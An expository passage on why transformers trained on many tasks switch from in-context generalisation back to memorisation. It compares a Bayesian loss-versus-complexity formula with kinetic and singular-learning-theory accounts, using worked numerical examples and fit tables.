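The formula starts from an ordinary Bayesian learner. After n observations, the log probability it assigns to a predictor is the log of that predictor's prior minus n times the predictor's average loss. The difference between the two predictors' log probabilities is therefore nΔ(K) plus the difference between their log priors.

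For an ideal learner, n would grow in proportion to s. But a neural network's excess loss typically falls as s^(−α), so it learns less from later steps than from early ones. Its total improvement by step s is proportional to 1 + 2^(−α) + … + s^(−α), which grows roughly as s^(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues therefore set the effective number of observations to γ s^(1−α). If α = 0.5, a network has to train four times as long to collect twice the evidence.

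The prior favours simple predictors. If B bits are enough to describe a predictor, its prior probability is proportional to 2^(−B^κ), so

P(K) = ln 2 × [B_M(K)^κ − B_G^κ]

The exponent κ (β in the original paper) adjusts for how strongly a transformer penalises complexity. No program can find the shortest description in general, so the experimenters compressed each predictor's code and data with four standard programs and used the size of the smallest file as the estimate of complexity. For the memorising predictor, this file includes the table of training tasks, so it grows with K.

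Early in training the penalty dominates, and w is close to 0. As evidence accumulates, the lower loss of the memorising predictor outweighs its complexity. The two predictors have equal weight when η = 0, which gives the time of transience:

s\* = [P(K) / (γ Δ(K))]^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks delays this crossover because it lengthens the table, which raises P(K), and because retrieval then needs more context to pick out one task, which lowers Δ(K).

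The derivation is loose in one step, where it uses a single value of the constant γ for both predictors and every K. γ absorbs the predictor's loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with K. The justification for the formula therefore depends more on how well it fits the data than on the derivation.

### A numerical case

With eight types of ball and training sequences of L = 128 balls, counting has a total loss per sequence about 9.2 nats higher than a predictor that knows the urn. Retrieval's total loss is higher by about ln K, where K is the number of urns. With 64 urns, retrieval's loss is about 5.1 nats per sequence lower than counting's, or 0.040 nats per ball.

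Suppose that the code for counting compresses to 8,000 bits and that each memorised urn adds 250 bits. Suppose also that κ = 0.3, α = 0.5 and γ = 1. For 64 urns, the penalty is

P = 0.693 × (24,000^0.3 − 8,000^0.3) = 4.0

and the crossover comes at s\* = (4.0 / 0.040)², or 10,000 steps.

| Number of urns K | Penalty P | Advantage Δ per ball | Crossover s\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.0 | 0.040 | 10,000 |
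| 128 | 6.4 | 0.035 | 33,000 |
| 256 | 9.6 | 0.030 | 102,000 |

In this example, doubling the number of urns roughly triples the time of transience. The change also happens slowly. With 64 urns, the memorising predictor's weight rises from 10% at about 2,000 steps to 90% at about 24,000.

### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the formula with 72 maps of networks' behaviour, each covering 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. The maps came from experiments on urns, linear regression and classification, the last using a noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task.

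For each map, they fitted only three parameters, α, κ and γ, using 80% of the combinations of K and s. The linear interpolation that Park and colleagues used fits every combination separately, so it would have needed more than 900 fitted weights per map.

| Task | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation between w and the network's measured position between the predictors |
|---|---|---|
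| Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | 0.97 (share of variance explained) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

The fit was also good on the remaining 20% of settings. But these were scattered among the fitted ones, and the maps mostly change smoothly from counting to memorising, so the high correlations are not very surprising. Removing parameters was a harder test. Without κ, the formula penalised complexity far too strongly, and without α, it predicted memorising much too early.

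The experimenters also looked for transience in much longer runs, with 256 urns for 2 million steps and 512 urns for 10 million. The time of transience grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted, but in both runs transience came later than the formula implied.

Those runs used a learning rate that decreased during training. With a constant rate, networks often levelled off before fully switching to memorising, whereas in the formula w approaches 1. Lowering the rate helped in some cases, but the effect was fragile. In linear regression, it worked when the rate first increased for 500 steps but failed when it increased for 5,000.

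In three of the classification maps, where the items had 16 dimensions, networks trained on few items memorised them much more readily than expected from the file sizes of the predictors' code. Evidently, a program that is short in Python can be hard for a transformer to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected these maps by hand, multiplying the size of the generalising predictor's code by five, which restored a good fit.

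This matters for the Markov task, where they did not test the formula but expect it to extend easily to four rules. However, unigram and bigram inference each take a few lines of code, and the two retrieval rules can use the same list of matrices, so file size does little to explain why the networks count states before they count transitions. Park and colleagues argue that the bigram rules need a more complex circuit, but they leave a proper definition of circuit complexity to later work.

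### Complexity measured in the weights

One way to define complexity for a particular network is to ask how precisely its weights must be set. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They used singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many different weights produce the same predictions. In its standard approximation, the log odds after s observations are

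η ≈ sΔ − (λ_M − λ_G) ln s

The coefficient λ is roughly half the number of weights that need precise values in a solution. A solution is simple if its weights can vary in many directions without raising the loss. The complexity penalty grows only logarithmically with training, so a more complex solution with a lower loss eventually wins.

Wurgaft and colleagues note that this gives a trade-off similar to theirs, but without the slowdown in learning that α describes. λ suits the architecture better than file size does, but calculating it requires actual weights. Carroll and colleagues therefore could not calculate it for an ideal predictor, and their comparison with the two predictors remained qualitative.

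### Speed and shared parts

In their kinetic account, Gibson and colleagues put more weight on history, since an early lead can decide which circuit wins at the lower threshold in K. They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity. In their view, this difference in causes is why earlier studies could describe the same change as either a race or a storage problem. They also note a similar pattern in diffusion models, which generalise early, memorise later if the dataset is small enough, and stop overfitting beyond a dataset size that depends on the model.

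Competing circuits can share parts, whereas a race assumes they are separate. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which a hybrid strategy, combining the context with knowledge stored in the weights, competed with in-context learning and eventually replaced it. Yet in-context learning emerged quickly only because the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. The paper calls this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". Singh and colleagues reproduced it in a small mathematical model, which helped them find a setup where in-context learning lasted.

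In the transformers trained on Markov chains, the two bigram circuits also share parts, because both start with the same copying and pair-encoding steps. Bigram retrieval combines information from the context with stored knowledge.

However, the induction head can form without a memorising solution. It did so in the networks of Edelman and colleagues, which had nothing to memorise. It is more plausible that the induction head helps bigram retrieval develop, because a network with an induction head already has the first layer that bigram retrieval needs. Park and colleagues suggest that bigram retrieval may develop on top of bigram inference. But with four chains, bigram retrieval develops without bigram inference, so the shared layer could at most speed it up.

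### Where the accounts disagree

Speed explains the lower threshold better than loss and complexity do. In the Bayesian formula, w depends on K, s and the fitted constants, so networks that differ only in their random seed should behave alike. But near the lower threshold, Gibson and colleagues' networks split into two groups, one with an induction head and one without. A single value of w could match the average behavior of these networks, but it would match hardly any of them individually.

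Their intervention on learning speed supports the same conclusion, because slowing part of the induction head's learning raised the threshold without changing any rule's loss or description length. Wurgaft and colleagues define the prior broadly enough to include the learning procedure, so they could count slower learning as extra complexity. But the compressed files would be the same size as before, so the formula could not have predicted the change.

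A lower training loss can explain why a network later abandons a rule that already works and returns to memorised tasks, whereas a head start can't. Wurgaft and colleagues also observed this transience in one-layer networks trained on urn tasks, which never formed an induction head. The return therefore doesn't depend on an induction head degrading or being overtaken by another circuit.

The accounts disagree most clearly about large K. In the Bayesian formula, the time of transience becomes infinite only if the memorising predictor loses its advantage. For ten-state chains and L = 256, this advantage is about 0.18 nats per token at K = 64 and still 0.16 at K = 7,000. A network trained on 7,000 chains should therefore eventually memorise them, but Gibson and colleagues estimate that the return stops happening at about this number. The formula doesn't limit how much a network can store, so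 it may fail at large K even if it works well for smaller K.

The two groups may also disagree about how quickly the delay grows. With urns, it grew faster than the number of tasks. The same growth with Markov chains would mean more than an eightfold increase between 128 and 1,024 chains, but the curve that Gibson and colleagues fitted rises by only about a third. However, the two groups measure the delay differently. Gibson and colleagues measure it up to the point where the training loss first drops below that of ideal bigram inference, which takes only a little memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues measure it up to the point where the network is halfway between the two predictors. Applying both criteria to the same networks trained on Markov chains would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of criterion.

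Linear regression has a similar measurement problem. Raventós and colleagues reported that, above a threshold number of tasks, networks only get closer to the best rule for new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks were approaching both this general rule and the memorising predictor, and the memorising predictor faster. They call this a refutation. The result shows that memorising continues above the threshold, but the idea that these networks will eventually move away from the general rule is an extrapolation from the trend.

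### Can the weights change with context?

In the Bayesian formula, w is fixed once training ends, so the network gives retrieval the same weight after five tokens as after 400, and on a new chain as on a training chain. The network's behaviour can still change with context, but only because the predictions of q_M and q_G change.

Park and colleagues instead attribute early ascent to weights that depend on context length, but a mixture with fixed weights can produce the same kind of error curve.

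Suppose a network has memorised the staying and switching chains from the earlier example, and always gives bigram retrieval a weight of one quarter and bigram inference three quarters. We then test it on a new chain that stays in A with probability 0.9 but in B with probability only 0.2. Most transitions are stays, so retrieval selects the staying chain, whose predictions after a B are badly wrong.

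The table shows the predicted probability that the next symbol is B when the context ends in B. The true probability is 0.2, and the error is the KL divergence with the prediction as its first argument.

| Context | Retrieval | Counting | Fixed mixture | Error in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| AAAAAB | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| About 90 tokens, with 10 earlier departures from B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
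| About 900 tokens, with 100 earlier departures from B | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

As the context grows, the error rises and then falls well below its starting value. The network appears to retrieve the wrong chain and then switch to counting. This can happen with fixed weights because retrieval settles after a few tokens, while counting keeps improving for hundreds.

A single rule can make the error curve rise and then fall, as add-one unigram inference does on ten-state chains. An early rise is therefore weak evidence that the weights depend on context.

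### Measuring the weights

To separate the two readings, an experimenter could calculate the weight that each prediction implies. With only two rules, this is

w_t = ⟨(q − q_G) · (q_M − q_G)⟩ / ⟨|q_M − q_G|²⟩

where the dot multiplies the two lists of differences state by state and adds up the products. The averages run over many sequences of the same length t. In the example, AAAAAB gives (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 0.25, and the longer contexts give 0.25 as well. A network that really switched from retrieval to counting would have a weight near 1 in AAAAAB and near 0 in the long contexts. For the single token B the weight is undefined, because both rules make the same prediction.

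w_t should be measured separately on training chains and new chains. If it differs between them at the same length, the network is responding to how closely the sequence resembles the training chains, not just to its length.

A stricter Bayesian learner would respond in exactly this way. It would treat the current context as further evidence about which predictor to trust:

w_t / (1 − w_t) = e^η × q_M(context) / q_G(context)

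Here q_M(context) and q_G(context) are the probabilities that the two predictors give to the whole context. For 64 ten-state chains and the bigram rules, 100 tokens from a training chain favour retrieval by more than 20 nats, while 100 from a new chain favour counting by about 30. After 100 tokens from a new chain, this learner would therefore rely almost entirely on counting, even if training had left retrieval with 98% of the weight (η = 4).

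The trained networks don't update this strongly. Late in training, Park and colleagues' network followed a memorised chain even when tested on the repeated sequence 0, 1, 2. But their networks did slightly better on new chains than expected with fixed weights. Partial updating, perhaps through the retrieval trigger they proposed, would explain this. So would a retrieval circuit that makes less extreme predictions on new chains than the ideal rule does.

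A plot of ln [w_t / (1 − w_t)] against the evidence ln [q_M(context) / q_G(context)] could distinguish these possibilities. The slope would be 0 for fixed weights, 1 for full Bayesian updating and between 0 and 1 for partial updating. Wurgaft and colleagues leave how behaviour changes within a context to future work.

The sampling method of Aswadi and colleagues offers a second test, because full updating and fixed weights would also produce different continuations from the network. Under full updating, each continuation gradually settles on either a memorised matrix or a new one, so the sampled matrices would form two groups. Under fixed weights, the counting part reproduces the continuation's frequencies so far, while the retrieval part keeps shifting them towards a memorised row. After n departures from a state, the average distance from that row shrinks only as n^(−w), so with w = 0.25,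 halving the distance takes 16 times as many departures. Continuations of a few hundred states would therefore mostly end between the new matrix and the memorised one.

### Longer training sequences in the Bayesian formula

Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the training sequence length L, using 128, 256 and 320 balls for the urns, 16, 32 and 64 examples for linear regression, and 128, 256 and 384 items for classification. They refitted the formula's three parameters for each length, and it captured the maps at all of them. They do not say which way a longer sequence moves the boundary between memorising and generalising.

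The formula alone doesn't determine whether a longer context delays or hastens the return to memorised urns. For 64 urns, doubling L from 128 to 256 lowers retrieval's advantage from 0.040 to 0.029 nats per ball. If α were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the return would take nearly twice as long. But each sequence now contains twice as many balls, so the advantage per sequence rises from 5.1 to 7.3 nats. If γ doubled along with L, the return would take only about half as long as at L = 128. The definition of γ allows it to depend on L, so the fitted values are needed to determine which effect is larger.

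Each value of L also requires training a new network, so these maps can show how longer training sequences change what a network learns, but not whether the weights inside one trained network shift as its context t grows.
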